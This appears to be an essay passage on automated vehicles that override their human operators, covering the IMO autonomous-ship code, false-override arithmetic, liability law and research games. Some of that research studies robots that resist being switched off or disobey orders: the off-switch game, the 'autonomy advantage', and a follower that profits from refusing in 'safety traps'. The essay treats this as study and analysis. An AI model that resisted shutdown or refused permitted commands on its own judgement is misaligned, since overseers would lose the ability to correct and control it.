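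Sixteen minutes is much longer than the second or two that a car has. It gives an operator time to read a warning, check the radar and respond, so an alarm provides most of the benefit of automatic action. An alarm may not be enough if the link to shore fails or little time is left. A turn made with four minutes left would clear the other ship by less than 700 metres even if the turning ship responded instantly, and large ships respond slowly.

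Turning early can be riskier than holding course. When the other ship is on the port side, it must give way, and the remotely operated ship should at first hold its course and speed. If software turned the ship instead, it could confuse the other crew and cause the collision the turn was meant to prevent. In a narrow channel, a turn to starboard may also run the ship aground.

These systems have only a short record to judge them by. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* notes that few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, although trials are increasing. IACS (2026), the association of ship classification societies, lists pilot projects that include automated ferries and long voyages under autonomous navigation, supervised by the ship's crew. Such voyages can show that the software works in ordinary traffic, but they reveal less about conflicts between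 the software and an operator ashore, because the supervisor is on the bridge and can see the ship's surroundings directly.

### What the IMO code says about human intervention

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if a crew aboard handles other functions, but excludes warships.

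The code uses "override" for a person taking control from the machine. These are its main provisions on who controls the ship:

| Situation | What the code asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Navigation by software or from ashore | People can override it from any place that can control navigation |
| A new or changed voyage plan | The system must not use it until the master, the ship's captain, has approved it |
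| Risk of collision | Action in good time that follows COLREG and does not create another intolerable risk |
| Conditions outside the ship's approved limits | The ship enters a predefined "fallback state" and notifies its crew and remote operators |
| Transfer of command | The new master has time to understand the situation before taking over |

The override must be simple to operate, work independently of the system it controls, and take effect immediately. The indirect method that the crew of Lufthansa 1829 had to use would not meet this standard.

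Because the provision covers both remote and autonomous navigation, a master on board should also be able to take control from an operator ashore. Under the code, the master should be on board if anyone else is. The code allows several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time. It must not be possible to steer the ship from two places at once, so that two people cannot send it conflicting orders. The code separately calls for navigation systems to coordinate with the ship's other systems so that their commands do not conflict.

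Under the rule on voyage plans, an autonomous system may draw up a plan, but it has to alert the master when conditions require a departure from the approved one. Williams's glider would have needed permission to reorder its goals under the same rule. A turn to avoid another ship is presumably different, since the system may deviate from the route within set limits and is supposed to act in good time to avoid collisions. The code does not specify when avoiding a ship becomes a change of plan, so designers and national authorities will have to decide this for each ship.

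The code gives the ship some authority through a fallback state, which its designers choose and test in advance. The ship should enter this state if it leaves its operational envelope, the code's term for its approved limits, such as those on area, weather, traffic and the quality of the link to shore. One failing system need not trigger the fallback if the ship as a whole can carry on safely, but a weak connection can. Read literally, the code could also require the fallback when a remote operator steers the ship out of its permitted area, and the ship would then be acting against the operator.

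Like an AUV's abort rule, a fallback state may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Stopping the engines is reasonable in the open sea on a calm day, but a ship that does it near rocks may drift onto them. Under the code, entering a fallback state must not itself create an intolerable risk, and some ships will need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

### Responsibility without the means to intervene

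Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) points out that the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from an office ashore. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, thinks naming a responsible person is not enough. He sees a risk of a "capability gap", in which a master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or technical means to act on it. For example, an immediate override switch is of little use to a master who learns of the danger with ten seconds left to act.

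The gap could widen if one centre supervises several ships. The code allows this, and calls for separate staffing documents for each ship and alerts sorted by ship. For example, under the code, a centre approved for one ship may need its approval reviewed if it takes on a second. A storm or satellite failure could put many ships in difficulty at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars, and a ship takes far longer to stop than a car.

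IMO plans a trial period before it makes the rules binding. It scheduled work on the framework for December 2026, expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, and wants the code in force on 1 January 2032. Neves da Luz argues that the trials should include people attempting overrides under time pressure, poor connections, alerts from several ships at once, and handovers between control centres. He considers counting voyages without casualties insufficient, and expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages.

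Such trials could also count false overrides, a figure that is missing for most vehicles that override people. The IMO asks ships to log enough data to reconstruct their automated decisions, but they may keep it for as little as 30 days. That is long enough for an accident investigation to begin. If a needless turn harmed nobody, though, the data could be deleted before anyone checked whether the turn was necessary.

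## Arguments for and against giving vehicles this authority

The IMO code gives people final authority over a ship's software, while an Airbus in normal law does not let its pilots exceed its limits by pulling back on the sidestick. Designers who want firm limits mostly fear operator error, while those who want a cancel control mostly fear machine error. Both fears are reasonable, and the right choice depends on how often the operator and the machine are wrong, what information each has, and how much harm a mistake would do.

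### The case for overriding people

The case for override is strongest when the operator cannot act at all. An aircraft that takes over from a pilot who has blacked out is not overruling his judgement, and the Auto GCAS saves show that a takeover can keep him alive. The best reply is that vehicles can rarely detect whether their operator is incapacitated. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by acting late, but a car at motorway speed often cannot safely wait.

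People who are awake also react late. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond travels 45 metres before starting to brake, while a computer can start braking in a fraction of that distance. But a fast response helps only if it is correct, and if the system acts before a person can react, nobody can catch its mistake beforehand.

Supporters of automation often cite an NHTSA finding that the driver was the "critical reason" for about 94% of the crashes it investigated. The agency warned that this term means the last failure before a crash, not its cause. The figure also leaves out crashes that drivers prevented, including ones that a machine would have caused. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a system that overrides them has to be very reliable to improve on their record.

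A vehicle may also detect things its operator cannot, such as a car in the blind spot or a hill hidden by cloud. This is a good reason to let it act on those dangers, but a weaker reason to give it general authority, because the operator may have information the vehicle lacks, such as what a police officer's wave means.

### Ten false overrides for each correct one

If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of safe commands causes about 100 false overrides for each correct one. A better detector might flag only 0.1% of safe commands and still catch 99% of dangerous ones. Out of a million commands, it would correctly override 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly override about 1,000 safe ones. That is still about ten false overrides for each correct one, so the detector does more good than harm only if a correct override prevents, on average, over ten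 times as much harm as a false one causes.

Catching more of the dangerous commands barely changes the ratio of false to correct overrides. A detector that caught all 100 would still make ten false overrides for each correct one. Reducing the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would bring the ratio down to about one to one.

Designers can also restrict the system to situations where danger is common. If one command in ten is dangerous, the same detector makes about 110 correct overrides for each false one. Pedal-error control does something similar by checking only cases of hard acceleration with an obstacle a few metres ahead.

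However, the example overstates the detector's benefit because it counts every dangerous command as a harm prevented. If operators would have corrected nine out of ten of these commands themselves, the system makes about 100 false overrides for each harm it actually prevents. This is another reason for the system to act late where that is physically possible.

### The case against

Sensors fail, as they did on Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX flights that crashed. But a disoriented pilot flying in cloud also gets false information, from his inner ear, so designers cannot avoid bad readings by leaving all control to the operator. They can limit how far and for how long a system may act on one reading, so that the operator can recover from its mistakes.

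Automated systems also miss context. Stopping a driver from hitting a barrier is usually right, but not when the car is on a railway line and may need to break through the barrier to escape. The best answer is to limit overrides to dangers for which context hardly matters. Almost no pilot wants to fly into a hillside, whatever the mission, whereas a driver may have many good reasons to cross a lane marking.

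Mirsky, writing about language models, warns that if a system can disobey instructions, an attacker may be able to use that ability to make it disobey its own safeguards, so the mechanism for disobedience needs protection too. Vehicles have a similar weakness. A false GPS signal could make a drone appear to be inside a restricted zone, causing its geofence to ground it.

The evidence that automation erodes skill comes mostly from autopilots. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but many had trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. An override system that acts once in a career should erode skill less, because the pilot is flying the rest of the time, but one that corrects a driver several times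 a minute could erode it more.

Operators may also take more risks if they expect the vehicle to save them. Anti-lock brakes limit a driver's braking to stop the wheels from locking. In the 1980s, researchers found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. But this effect need not cancel the benefit. Rear-end crashes fall by about half with automatic emergency braking, and because this figure comes from ordinary driving, it already includes the effect of any carelessness the system encourages.

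Mirsky points out that an override that contradicts a person's intuition may erode trust even when the outcome is good. An explanation can help, although in an emergency lasting two seconds it has to come afterwards. She cites research in which operators performed better when they could ask for information as they needed it than when they received it in a fixed sequence.

### The off-switch game

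These arguments depend on whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned that question into a simple model. A robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It has three choices:

- take an action at once, bypassing the person;
- propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off;
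- switch itself off.

Suppose a car's software estimates that a swerve has a 60% chance of being right. A correct swerve is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −10. Swerving at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the driver always judges correctly, proposing the swerve has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because he allows it when it is right and blocks it when it is wrong. Deferring to the driver is therefore worth 4 more than swerving at once.

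Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot useful information only if the robot is unsure of its goal.

The result changes when people make mistakes. If the driver judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the swerve is right or wrong, proposing it is worth

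0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4.

Deferring to the driver beats swerving at once only when *q*, the probability that the driver is right, is above 0.6. In this simplified version, a car that favours an action should defer only if the driver is more likely to be right than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that the car should not offer the child a big red off switch.

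In their own version, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that a person allows an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>),

where *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *β* at 5, the person allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time but an action worth 1 only 55% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sums up the difficulty: a robot that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows the person to be irrational, has less incentive to let itself be switched off.

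Making every machine very unsure of itself wouldn't solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the quality of its information. With more uncertainty, it deferred more but achieved less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

The game supports giving vehicles a cancel control, but two of its assumptions may not hold in practice. It assumes that asking the person has no drawback, but a car that waits for an answer may hit something first. A vehicle can avoid the wait by acting at once and letting the operator stop it. The game also assumes that the person's response is a considered judgement, but a pilot who doesn't cancel a fly-up may agree with it or be unconscious. Most drivers in the guardian angel study kept pressing the accelerator while the car braked, probably without meaning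 to overrule it.

### When each side sees something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a robot can do better by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational person.

Their example is an assistant that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

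| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Old code can do little damage, so asking about it wastes a chance to use what the assistant knows.

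Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. With most drivers and cars, each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't. The car may have detected a vehicle in the blind spot, while the driver has noticed a child about to step off the kerb. This favours dividing authority by type of danger instead of giving one side the final say on everything.

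Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, makes it best for the machine to defer less often. Their model assumes that the person is rational, that there is only one decision, and that getting the person's answer takes no time or effort, so it cannot show how common such cases are on a road. But it suggests that a clearer cockpit display is not enough reason to expect fewer overrides.

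### When disobedience beats obedience

A machine can also learn what a person wants from a series of commands. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, estimates the person's aims from all the orders so far, and takes the action that best fits the estimate. The paper uses the term "autonomy advantage" for the extra value this robot gains over one that simply follows orders.

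A robot that learns what a person wants from their orders can do at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided it has a correct model of that person. The best such robot should follow every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger its advantage eventually becomes, but the advantage takes longer to build up because the robot learns less from erratic orders. As the robot learns, it follows fewer orders, until it obeys only those it would have chosen itself.

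The advantage can become a disadvantage if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a car can travel at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, and its software models the driver's satisfaction as either rising or falling steadily with speed. Under that model, if speed matters to the driver at all, the best choice is always 30 or 70. When the driver asks for 50 to keep pace with the traffic, the software can only treat the request as a mistake and will never choose 50.

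In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience but eventually did better than the fully obedient robot. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first few orders regardless of its model, and records how often it would have refused the first order in a task if it had followed the model. Their preferred estimation method follows a first order whenever any set of aims could explain it, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something. If so, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders removed much of the harm caused by features missing from the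 model.

Vehicle makers could run a similar check by letting an override system make decisions without acting on them, then comparing those decisions with what drivers do. If the system would have overridden thousands of drivers who then arrived safely, it probably has a bad model of driving. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. That advice suits steering and speed, where drivers have many legitimate aims, better than it suits an aircraft's dive towards the ground.

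### A follower that gains from refusing

The two previous models concern a machine that is unsure what the person wants. Hornig and Mirsky consider a machine that knows which actions are dangerous. In their Intelligent Disobedience Game, a leader proposes an action and a follower either obeys or refuses. If the follower refuses, nothing changes. The leader can recognise a command that reaches the goal immediately but cannot tell whether any other command is harmful. The follower knows whether a command reaches the goal immediately, is otherwise harmless, or causes harm.

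The follower gains a point each time it refuses a harmful command, loses one for refusing a harmless command, and gets nothing when the leader reaches the goal. This scoring can reward the follower when the leader fails to reach the goal. If the leader enters an area with no safe path to the goal, the follower can keep earning points by refusing harmful commands for as long as the leader gives them. Hornig and Mirsky call such an area a "safety trap", where nobody gets hurt but the leader never reaches the goal.

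One argument is that a leader who plays well will still reach the goal whenever a safe path exists. If the goal is one step away, he can keep giving the command that reaches it, and the follower loses a point each time it refuses. The argument seems weaker when the goal is further away. Suppose "left" leads towards the goal and "right" leads into a trap, but the leader doesn't know this. The follower loses one point by refusing "left", but if the leader then tries "right", the follower comes out ahead after refusing two harmful commands. The scoring doesn't appear to rule this out.

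If the follower earned no point for a correct refusal and were penalised only for harm and needless refusals, it would have no reason to prefer the trap. Adding a small penalty for each step of delay would give it a reason to avoid the trap. Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in a follower that needs no reward for reaching the goal, because designers can then build it to handle safety alone. But a vehicle judged only on harm may stop too readily, like a robotaxi that waits in the middle of a junction.

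In the model, the follower also never misjudges a hazard, and the surroundings don't change. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a real assistant will make mistakes, which makes a trap more dangerous because the longer a vehicle stays among harmful options, the more chances it has to obey one by mistake.

### Five steps to a refusal

Mathematical models start with the aims and dangers already defined, whereas a real vehicle has to work them out. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, divide the task into five steps. Their example is a robot guide whose blind handler insists on crossing a road as a car approaches. Auto GCAS makes a useful comparison:

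| Step | Robot guide at the road | Auto GCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global objectives: what must always hold | Keep the handler safe | Stay clear of the ground |
| Local objectives: what the person wants now | Reach a destination | Not considered |
| Plan recognition: how the person means to get it | Use this crossing | Not considered |
| Consistency check: whether the command conflicts with the objectives | Crossing now is dangerous | The escape path is about to touch the terrain |
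| Mediation: what to do about it | Wait, or lead the way to another crossing | Roll, pull up and hand back control |

Auto GCAS probably works so well partly because it skips the two steps that require guessing what a person intends. For the same reason, it can only prevent a crash, not help the pilot finish the attack run.

Mirsky and Stone would not credit a system as simple as Auto GCAS with intelligent disobedience. They exclude a wheelchair that stops its user from hitting a wall, because it does not reason about where the user wants to go. They also want a robot to resolve conflicts by asking or explaining where it can, and suggest measuring how often it does so without disobeying.

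### Five tests for a command

A refusal can also have reasons other than danger. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions a robot should answer before it accepts a command:

1. Do I know how to do it?
2. Am I physically able to do it?
3. Can I do it now, given my other goals?
4. Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
5. Would it violate a rule or principle?

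Robotaxis face the fourth question, whether a person has the authority to give a command, when somebody in the road waves them through a red light. Briggs and Scheutz programmed their robot so that a supervisor could give most commands, but only an administrator could give certain others.

A demonstration of the tests used a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table. A person told it to walk forward, and it refused because its sonar found no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, it refused again and said that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated the promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when told to again.

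The explanation mattered because the person could learn from it which fact the robot was missing. Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes another demonstration, in which a person told the robot to walk into a wall he knew was not solid. Without a way to give the robot that fact, he could not have corrected the false override. The weakness is that the robot took the promise on trust, much as DJI's drones accepted a pilot's declaration that he had permission to fly.

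The safety rule is too simple for a vehicle. It treats an action as unsafe if it could possibly harm anyone, however unlikely the harm. A car that applied it literally could never drive, so the rule would need a probability threshold in place of "possibly". Most emergencies would also leave the car too little time to discuss the decision. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, treat how a robot should refuse as a separate problem from whether it should refuse.

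### Who has the last word in law

Laws on aircraft, cars and ships all give a person authority over the vehicle, but in different ways.

In the United States, federal aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as necessary. The FAA has certified Airbus airliners with hard limits on pilots' commands, so it evidently does not read the rule as a right to exceed such limits. Remote pilots of small drones have a similar emergency power, which a strict geofence could prevent them from using.

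The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) notes that the convention treats control as one person's ability to steer the vehicle directly. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allows driver-assistance systems that influence how the vehicle is driven if they meet the relevant UN technical regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

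Under the convention, a car could lawfully have an override that the driver cannot cancel if a UN regulation allowed it. The current regulation on emergency braking requires that drivers be able to interrupt it, so an override without a cancel control would probably need a new regulation. A further amendment to the convention, in force since 2022, lets an automated system stand in for the driver if it meets national rules. The United States is not a party to the convention.

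Under SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, neither the owner, the charterer, the operating company nor "any other person" may prevent a shipmaster from taking a decision that, in his professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life or to protect the marine environment. Because the company that installs a ship's software is a person, a software limit that the master could not override would be difficult to reconcile with this rule if it stopped him from running a sinking ship aground to save the passengers. SOLAS also requires that crews using automatic steering be able to take manual control immediately in dangerous conditions, such as heavy traffic or poor visibility.

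The aviation and shipping rules were written mainly to settle disputes between people, such as a captain and an airline, or a master and a shipowner. They don't specify how often a machine may be wrong and still be given authority. Regulators decide that when they approve a particular system, so in practice technical standards influence overrides more than the broad statements about final authority do.

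### Who answers for a harmful override

If a vehicle overrides a safe command and hurts somebody, its maker should usually answer for the harm, because the maker chose the sensors and the threshold. Mirsky and Stone say that once a robot can override its handler, its designers become accountable for the consequences. Other cases are less simple:

| What went wrong | Who should usually answer |
| --- | --- |
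| The vehicle overrode a safe command | The maker |
| A badly repaired sensor caused the override | The repairer, and also the maker if one faulty sensor could cause serious harm |
| The operator knowingly cancelled a correct override | The operator |
| The vehicle let a dangerous command through | The operator, and also the maker if the system performed worse than promised |

Courts don't follow such a table exactly. In many American states, someone who claims a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. If a second sensor or a better check would have prevented the crash, a manufacturer therefore can't defend a false override simply by showing that the system prevents more crashes than it causes. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash.

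Juries can also divide the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal 2019 crash involving a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and was pressing the accelerator, which kept the car from braking on its own. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and Tesla said it would appeal. The case shows that giving drivers a way to cancel automatic braking may not settle who is responsible if they use it without realising.

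A new EU directive on product liability makes such claims easier to bring. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. The directive covers products sold from December 2026.

Liability also affects where makers set the threshold. Take again a missed override that costs 99 times as much as a false one, which puts the right threshold at 1%. If the maker pays the full cost of false overrides but only a tenth of the cost of missed ones, which courts tend to blame on the operator, its own best threshold is

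1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

If overriding a command could lead to a lawsuit, the vehicle would let through commands with a 5% chance of disaster. Rules that require a minimum level of protection, such as those for emergency braking, can correct this. Makers that did not have to pay for false overrides would instead set the threshold for overriding too low.

Some harmful overrides may have no obvious culprit. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe four kinds of "responsibility gap":

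- nobody deserves the blame;
- nobody involved can explain what the system did;
- no public official can account for it;
- the people who had a duty to prevent it were not able to carry it out.

Qantas 72 is close to an example of the first responsibility gap, since engineers had tested the filter and nobody had thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Legal liability can fill part of this gap, because an injured passenger can be compensated even when nobody is at fault. Liability does less about the fourth gap, which applies to pilots who were responsible for a 737 MAX but did not know that MCAS existed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely control.

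Some philosophers doubt that these gaps are new or important. Santoni de Sio and colleagues reply that people who do not expect to answer for a system may be less able and less motivated to prevent harm. They propose two conditions for keeping a system under meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, who may include designers and regulators as well as the driver. The second, "tracing", requires that any dangerous event can be linked to a human being.

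Auto GCAS meets the first condition well, since its designers built the threshold around pilots' limits. To meet the second, a maker has to record who approved the threshold and on what evidence, and the vehicle has to record the operator's command, the sensor readings and when it took over. Investigators reconstructed the Qantas upset from such recordings. Without them, an injured person may be unable to show that the vehicle overrode the operator.
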